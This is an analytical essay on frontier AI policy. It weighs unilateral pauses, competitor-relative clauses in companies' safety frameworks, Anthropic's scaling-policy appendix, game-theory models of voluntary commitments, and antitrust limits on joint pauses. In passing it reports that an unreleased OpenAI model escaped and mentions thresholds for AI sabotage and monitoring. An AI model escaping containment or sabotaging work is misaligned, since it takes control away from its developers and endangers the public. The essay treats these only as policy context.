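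OpenAI has a good point that no company should decide how fast the whole industry moves, but this conflicts less than it seems to with one company pausing alone. A company that pauses decides only its own pace, and continuing at full speed is also a decision made without a democratic process. OpenAI itself paused frontier training about ten weeks after publishing the blueprint, without waiting for a law.

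OpenAI's more recent statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), argues that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. This is another reason to hesitate about a lone pause, because if one of a handful of leading companies stopped for good, the others would have more power. The argument is stronger against leaving the frontier permanently than against a delay of a few weeks.

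Karpf distrusts the companies altogether. He thinks Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may be sincere, but notes that the company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A slowdown that applied to everyone would preserve whatever lead Anthropic had. The objection to slowing alone is equally convenient for the company in front, because it implies that the leader should keep going. Either argument could still be right, but their convenience to the leader is a good reason to let someone else judge them.

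David Sacks meant to expose that convenience in September when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for a law. Constantin (2026) explained in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline AI companies, so he wanted them to slow down without getting regulation in return. According to Berkowitz, Sacks also warned that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. If he is right, accepting his dare would help China.

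The dare is still a fair test of sincerity, because a company that believes it is moving dangerously fast can take at least some easy steps without a law. Altman quickly answered that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, though he added that pacing does not mean stopping, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he also accepted that putting safety first would have a downside, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

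Anthropic's delays in November were also a partial answer. But failing the test would not prove what Sacks said it would. A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to follow it alone, just as a factory owner can support a pollution law without first shutting the factory. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took this view. One of them, Shengjia Zhao of Meta, commented that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

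### Pausing to be believed

The best argument for a developer pausing alone assumes that the developer will fall behind its competitors. Supporters want the pause to change what other people believe, and the pause is convincing because it puts the developer at a disadvantage.

Companies often warn that AI is dangerous while selling it, so a warning by itself persuades few people. Suppose that a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has found a serious danger. The minister expects the company to issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. After hearing a warning, the minister should put the chance of real danger at

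(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%.

Now suppose the company stops training its next model and loses billions of dollars as a result. The minister thinks there is a 50% chance it would do this if the danger were real and a 5% chance if it weren't. The same calculation now gives an 81% chance that the danger is real. A pause is a much more effective warning than a speech because a company would rarely accept such a loss without a serious reason.

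If a company pauses without explaining why, rivals and officials might not take the pause as a warning. They might decide that the company had technical trouble, was short of money or wanted attention. To persuade other specialists, the company would have to show them what it had found, preferably after trying the obvious repairs and asking outsiders to check the results. It would also have to avoid teaching anyone how to build the dangerous system.

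OpenAI had an obvious explanation for its pause in August, because an unreleased model had escaped. The pause may account for some of its rivals' interest in slowing down the next month, though they were also responding to the incidents. Anthropic's delay in November followed no incident, by Amodei's account. It showed that the company was willing to give something up, but it gave governments no new reason to be afraid.

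Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project recommend pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's government seems determined to race regardless, they recommend resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

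Hoel's result may not apply to this plan, even though the United States would make its concession before the talks, because both countries in the example know exactly what the other wants. Chinese leaders may suspect that American talk of safety is a trick to keep them behind, and a pause that puts some of the American lead at risk is evidence that it isn't. Unlike the demolition of a power plant, a pause can also be reversed, so the United States would still have something to offer. If China used a two-month pause to catch up, a lead of six months would shrink to four.

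A single company can do less with this plan because it cannot negotiate for the United States, lift export controls or promise that its competitors will stay paused. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google continued, Chinese officials would learn something about Anthropic's fears but little about American policy.

### Two acts of unilateral disarmament

Governments have given up weapons without waiting for their rivals, with very different results. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on Soviet action.

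The United States gave up little by renouncing germ weapons unilaterally, because they were slow and unpredictable and its nuclear forces already deterred an attack. In this respect the renunciation was more like installing a cheap filter than like pausing AI development. If American scientists had gone on to make germ weapons cheap and reliable, weaker countries could have copied them.

It also helped bring about a treaty. Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons in the same agreement. The Soviet Union accepted the narrower ban in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature the following April. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, but it had no inspection system.

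The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the main Soviet organisation for biological weapons, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991 and finding no weapons programme. The United States had ended its programme more than twenty years earlier, but it had not convinced the people whose behaviour it most wanted to change.

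The other case went better. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range, ground-launched nuclear weapons from abroad and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals eight days later, and Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The two sides took thousands of warheads out of service. By contrast, their treaty on long-range weapons, signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

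Bush and Gorbachev moved so fast because both governments worried about who would end up controlling the nuclear weapons scattered across the Soviet Union. The country was breaking up, and a coup had almost removed Gorbachev in August. Each side also kept thousands of long-range warheads, so neither would have been defenceless if the other had cheated. Neither side inspected the other's withdrawals, and American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out everything it had promised.

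Some of the conditions of 1991 exist among American AI companies today. Their leaders say they share a fear, and one company can respond to another's step within days. The situation between the United States and China is closer to that of 1969, because neither side can be sure that the other shares its worry or would keep its word.

However, neither case supports a long pause by one developer. The United States could tolerate cheating in both, because its security rested on other weapons. A developer that stopped for a year might have nothing comparable to fall back on if a rival secretly continued and used AI to speed up its own research. The more a developer would lose if a rival cheated, the more it needs a way to check on its rivals before it stops.

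Anthropic says such checks are harder for AI than for missiles because companies can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and the chips and electricity have many other uses. Anyone who secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. The participants would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Clark and Favaro cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as proof that rivals can verify an agreement about complex technology, but think the world took decades to build the necessary equipment and trust. Inspectors under that treaty could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. Inspecting a data centre would be harder because the same machines could be answering customers' questions or training a new model.

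A company that can't verify its rivals' conduct alone can still make its own easy to verify. If Soviet scientists had toured the American sites in 1972 instead of 1991, they would have lost one of their reasons for continuing. The METR staff inside Anthropic could similarly confirm that the company has slowed down. If OpenAI gave evaluators the same access, each company could learn whether the other had slowed down, without seeing its secrets, and would risk less by pausing first.

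## Should a safeguard depend on what rivals do?

A company that can check on its rivals can also promise to act on what it finds. For a biology filter, its promise could take three forms:

- *Unconditional*: keep the filter whatever other companies do.
- *Matching*: adopt a stricter filter if rivals do.
- *Competitor-relative*: keep the filter, but loosen it if a rival sells an equally capable model without one.

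A developer preserves the most of a safeguard's indirect value by committing to keep it whatever rivals do. If the safeguard is a filter, for example, it stays running, so rivals and officials can see that it works, and a jury can ask why another company lacks one. Rivals also learn that they can't get the developer to drop the filter by being careless themselves. But they have to believe the promise, and they may not if keeping it would ruin the developer.

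A matching commitment gives rivals a reason to adopt a stricter filter, because doing so can make the company adopt one too. But until they do, nobody is running the stricter filter, so nobody can learn what it costs or how often it fails, and regulators have no example to copy. The company could partly make up for this by building and testing the filter in advance.

If the commitment depends on what competitors do, the company still runs the filter at first, which shows that the filter is practicable even if the company later loosens it. Such a commitment weakens the filter's effect on expectations more, because a rival without a filter can quote the company's own policy as evidence that a filter achieves little unless everyone has one.

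A commitment to keep a safeguard only while competitors keep theirs can also work as a threat. In a hypothetical example, company B would save $20 million a year by dropping its filter and, as long as company A kept its own, would win another $30 million of business from customers who dislike A's filter. If A would respond by dropping its filter too, B would gain only the $20 million. That could deter B if it expects two unfiltered models to bring it more than $20 million in extra lawsuits and scandals. But most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the industry, so B may not count it.

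A commitment's starting point matters as much as its condition. If neither company can tell how strict the other is, two companies with competitor-relative commitments both stay strict because neither can prove that the other is lax, while two with matching commitments both stay lax for lack of proof that the other is strict.

### What the companies have written

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. The six frameworks vary a good deal in how much they allow, and some have changed since.

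OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time. The clause applies if another developer develops or releases a model with a dangerous capability and lacks comparable safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may then adjust its own safeguards, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
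- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are demanding. The public acknowledgement is especially useful because regulators would learn from it that a leading company thinks the industry's protections are weakening.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI still relied on the April 2025 version in September, when it rated its Astra model a critical hacking risk in *Path to Astra*. It does not appear to have published a replacement yet.

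The revision could matter a lot, because some of OpenAI's newer safeguards use far more computing than a biology filter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing being monitored. A rival that skipped such monitoring would save a lot of computing, and OpenAI would be tempted to follow. However, OpenAI did not make its training pause in August depend on what rivals did, which shows that a company can act more strictly in an emergency than its policy requires.

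Google DeepMind's reasoning is closer to the idea that a lone safeguard is futile. When it introduced the second version of its framework in February 2025, it called security a collective-action problem (Google DeepMind, 2025). In that version, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed this line in September 2025, but called its security recommendations "of limited social utility" unless the entire frontier field applied them. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), from April, keeps a similar passage about measures whose "social value is significantly reduced" unless developers apply them broadly.

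The passage is often right about direct risk reduction. A thief who wants any frontier model can steal the least protected one, so the public gains little if Google guards its own models more tightly. But the passage leaves out the indirect value of a safeguard. If Google showed that much tighter security was workable, governments would find it easier to require it of every developer.

Version 3.1 also lets Google consider rivals' weak safeguards when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few protections. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the passage does not require Google to stay stricter than those rivals or to announce that it used the comparison. Google leaves the comparison out of its corresponding test for releasing models that can automate AI research, although it may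 still compare its security with other companies'. This distinction is sensible because the risks of losing control of AI add up across developers.

Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, because an attacker denied one could use the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. In their frameworks from the same month, Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with other tools already available, and Microsoft explicitly included open-weight models.

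Other industries seldom relax safeguards because a rival is less careful. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport rules do use a comparison, known by the French acronym GAMAB, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so a careless competitor does not lower the standard.

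### How standards could fall

A company also has to apply its clause correctly. Williams and colleagues divide this into three steps: the company must show that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that loosening its own would add little risk. Companies struggle with the first step even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A rival's published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and it may keep some of its safeguards secret. Each of these problems makes it easier to justify loosening, and a company under commercial pressure has little reason to look for them. Even if a company gets all three steps right, Williams and colleagues think the industry's standards could erode in two ways.

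The first is a sudden race to the bottom. Suppose five companies each block 90% of dangerous requests and one of them drops to 30%. If the other four have clauses that let them match the weakest competitor, they can drop to 30% too. Under OpenAI's fourth condition they would have to stay above 30%, but 31% would be enough. OpenAI's second condition would be the main obstacle, since all four would have to show that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

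The second is a gradual build-up of increases that each seem too small to matter. In another invented example, the yearly chance of a catastrophe from AI is 1%, and every company considers a change acceptable if it raises the current total by no more than a twentieth. Six companies take turns to loosen a safeguard, and each uses its full allowance:

| Changes made | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
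|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.05% |
| 6 (each company once) | 1.34% |
| 12 (each company twice) | 1.80% |
| 24 (each company four times) | 3.23% |

Each company can truthfully say it added only a twentieth, yet the total has more than tripled. The companies could prevent this by measuring every change against the original 1% and sharing a single allowance of 0.05 points. But somebody would have to track the total for the whole industry, and no company can see all its rivals' changes. Williams and colleagues think both kinds of erosion are plausible unless a regulator or similar body intervenes or monitors the companies.

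Legal liability may restrain companies somewhat. A company that installs a safeguard and later weakens it can't easily tell a court that the harm was unforeseeable, because installing the safeguard showed that it foresaw the danger. It may also be unable to escape liability by arguing that a careless rival would have caused the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a man who falls ill after working at five asbestos mines, when the dust from any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each owner could argue that he would have fallen ill without its mine, but some courts would hold all five liable. Courts have not yet tested how far this reasoning extends to AI.

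### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic has used all three forms of commitment. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception into a competitor-relative clause. If another company was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then press the US government to act.

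In February 2026, Anthropic changed how its safeguards depend on what competitors do. As GovAI explains, it used to start from a high level of protection and could go lower if competitors did not keep up. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The change did not reduce any safeguards already in place.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, sets out four thresholds, each with a company plan and an industry-wide recommendation:

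| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed for new weapons of this kind | Extend equally strong protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same case for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
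| Sabotage sensitive work, if its aims went wrong | Report on its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Argue convincingly that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate or greatly speed up research | Log and analyse all critical AI development, pursue security "moonshots", test alignment, improve its own search for jailbreaks, and publish externally reviewed reports | Argue convincingly that neither state-backed attackers, insiders up to the chief executive, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

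The plan and the recommendation are nearly the same in the first row, and Anthropic expects to satisfy both. They differ most in the last row, where Anthropic promises to do a lot of work but does not guarantee a particular level of safety for AI this advanced.

Anthropic may also still take competitors into account, in a new form. If it concludes that AI is imposing a high risk on the world, it may go ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the board's members, must approve the report. This is a better check than leaving the decision to the chief executive, but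 both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The matching commitments are in an appendix to the policy. Two of the three concern *highly capable* models, those that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, so the threshold may be near, though the policy's test is stricter than that comparison.

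1. **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
2. **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a convincing argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.
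3. **A competitor has a better safeguard.** This is the promise to try to match a measure that works significantly better and costs no more. It applies at any level of capability, but Anthropic does not necessarily promise to delay anything while it catches up.

The word "every" considerably weakens the second promise. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of both being careful and proving it. The chance that all four do so is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the promise, so the least careful developer keeps much of the influence it had under the old clause.

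The first two scenarios also leave a large gap between them, because neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic has several close rivals and one of them is lax. The industry looked much like this in late 2026, when a delay might be most useful. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but rivals can't plan around a pause that it would only consider.

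Critics have called these commitments vague, and Karnofsky largely agrees in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He describes the appendix as a way to signal intentions and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both small. Anthropic can rarely be sure what safeguards its competitors have or how capable their unreleased models are, so a firmer promise might force it to take a burdensome step that nobody thought wise.

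### Did the change itself signal a retreat?

Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy, so when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it risked suggesting to them that such promises were optional. GovAI worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the Risk Reports and published safety goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

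In reply, Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would really have paused for long on its own because of such a policy. In his view, the promise would have distorted the plans of a company that cared about risk, and a company that made it for show would have dropped it as soon as it became inconvenient. He thinks Anthropic would have sent a much worse signal by waiting until the last moment to drop the promise, because its competitors would have learned that a company can scrap its commitments under pressure.

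He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would prefer to cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. In his view, some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity and would not want a joint slowdown. If he is right, a matching offer can't win those companies over. He wrote this in February, before the leaders of several rival companies endorsed slower progress, though their endorsement doesn't prove that they would accept a binding limit.

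A commenter on Karnofsky's post considers the change a broken promise, even though the policy's text had always allowed revisions. The commenter reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and used this to answer doubts about its intentions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression of a binding commitment.

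GovAI first reacted negatively but came to prefer an honest, weaker policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. It also thought the old promise had some value, because breaking it by deploying a dangerous model would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Both judgements are reasonable. The old promise was less valuable than it appeared, since few informed people expected Anthropic to keep it whatever the circumstances. But Anthropic has made its next promise less believable, and a promise that nobody believes will not influence rivals. Anthropic can repair some of the damage by keeping small, checkable commitments, such as the 14-day waiting period it announced in November.

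### When do voluntary promises hold?

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled this mathematically in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer works either safely, which is slower and costs more, or unsafely. A developer that has worked unsafely may suffer a disaster at the end and lose everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy the strategies that have earned the most.

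Suppose that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. The outcome without promises depends on the chance of disaster:

- Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk even for the two developers together, because 1.5 × (1 − 0.33) is about 1.
- Above 78%, the risk is high enough that safe work usually wins out.
- Between 33% and 78%, both would do better if both worked safely, but unsafe work spreads because each gains by outrunning the other.

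Han and colleagues then let the developers promise to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one developer breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows the violator down. A developer that refuses to promise is not punished.

Through much of the middle range, this makes safe work far more common. In the lower part of that range, the most successful strategy is to promise to work safely, do so if the other side promises too, punish cheating, and work unsafely if the other side refuses. At higher levels of risk, developers who work safely without any promise do best. If punishment is weak, or hurts the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers make promises they don't intend to keep.

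This gives some support to making a commitment depend on what rivals do. But in the winning strategy, the promise is mutual and breaking it leads to a penalty, and the companies' policies lack both features. Anthropic can revise Appendix A whenever its board agrees, and no rival can punish it for doing so. California can fine a company for breaking its published framework, but it can't stop the company from publishing a weaker one first.

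The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. So when Han and colleagues find that unsafe work is best for everyone at low levels of risk, "everyone" means the two developers. If a disaster would also kill bystanders, society would want safe work at much lower levels of risk than the developers would. In an earlier version of the model with more competitors, the range in which fear of disaster is enough to keep developers working safely disappears as their number grows.

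### What antitrust law allows

The features that make a promise hold in this model are also the most likely to make it illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output, whatever its justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors not to develop or sell something.

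In Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which testers examine each new model for dangerous capabilities. If one fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and all of them resume once they have dealt with the danger. There are three main ways to organise this:

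- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.
- The companies sign a formal agreement with each other. A court might condemn this automatically.

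Safety may be a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would harm people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even if the federal government approved.

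A company that publishes its own commitment faces much less risk under competition law than one that signs a pact. Clauses that let a company loosen a safeguard if its rivals do are the least likely to cause legal trouble, since loosening a safeguard usually increases sales. The commitments with the least legal risk are therefore the ones that do most to erode standards. A promise to match a rival's filter is also fairly low-risk, because the company keeps selling its model.

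A public promise to pause if rivals pause is harder to classify. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had told investors on a call that the company would stop undercutting its only competitor if the competitor did the same. The commission treated this public invitation as unlawful in itself, under a separate law against unfair competition, without claiming that the two companies had reached an agreement. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if others verifiably did. That statement has a similar structure, although its purpose is very different and it sets no prices.

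Courts can also infer an agreement that nobody signed. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and asking them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that they had discussed it with each other. If an AI company published a detailed timetable for a pause and named the rivals it expected to join, and they all stopped on the same day, a plaintiff could cite that case. Companies that stopped at different times, for their own documented reasons, would be much easier to defend.

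The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked for protection for joint safety work. Felstead suggests that new guidance could explain when a court should weigh the benefits of a pause rather than condemn it automatically, but guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. If Congress instead required developers to stop at a defined level of danger, the antitrust risk would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Without such a law, a company that wants to pause takes the least legal risk by doing so whether or not others join.
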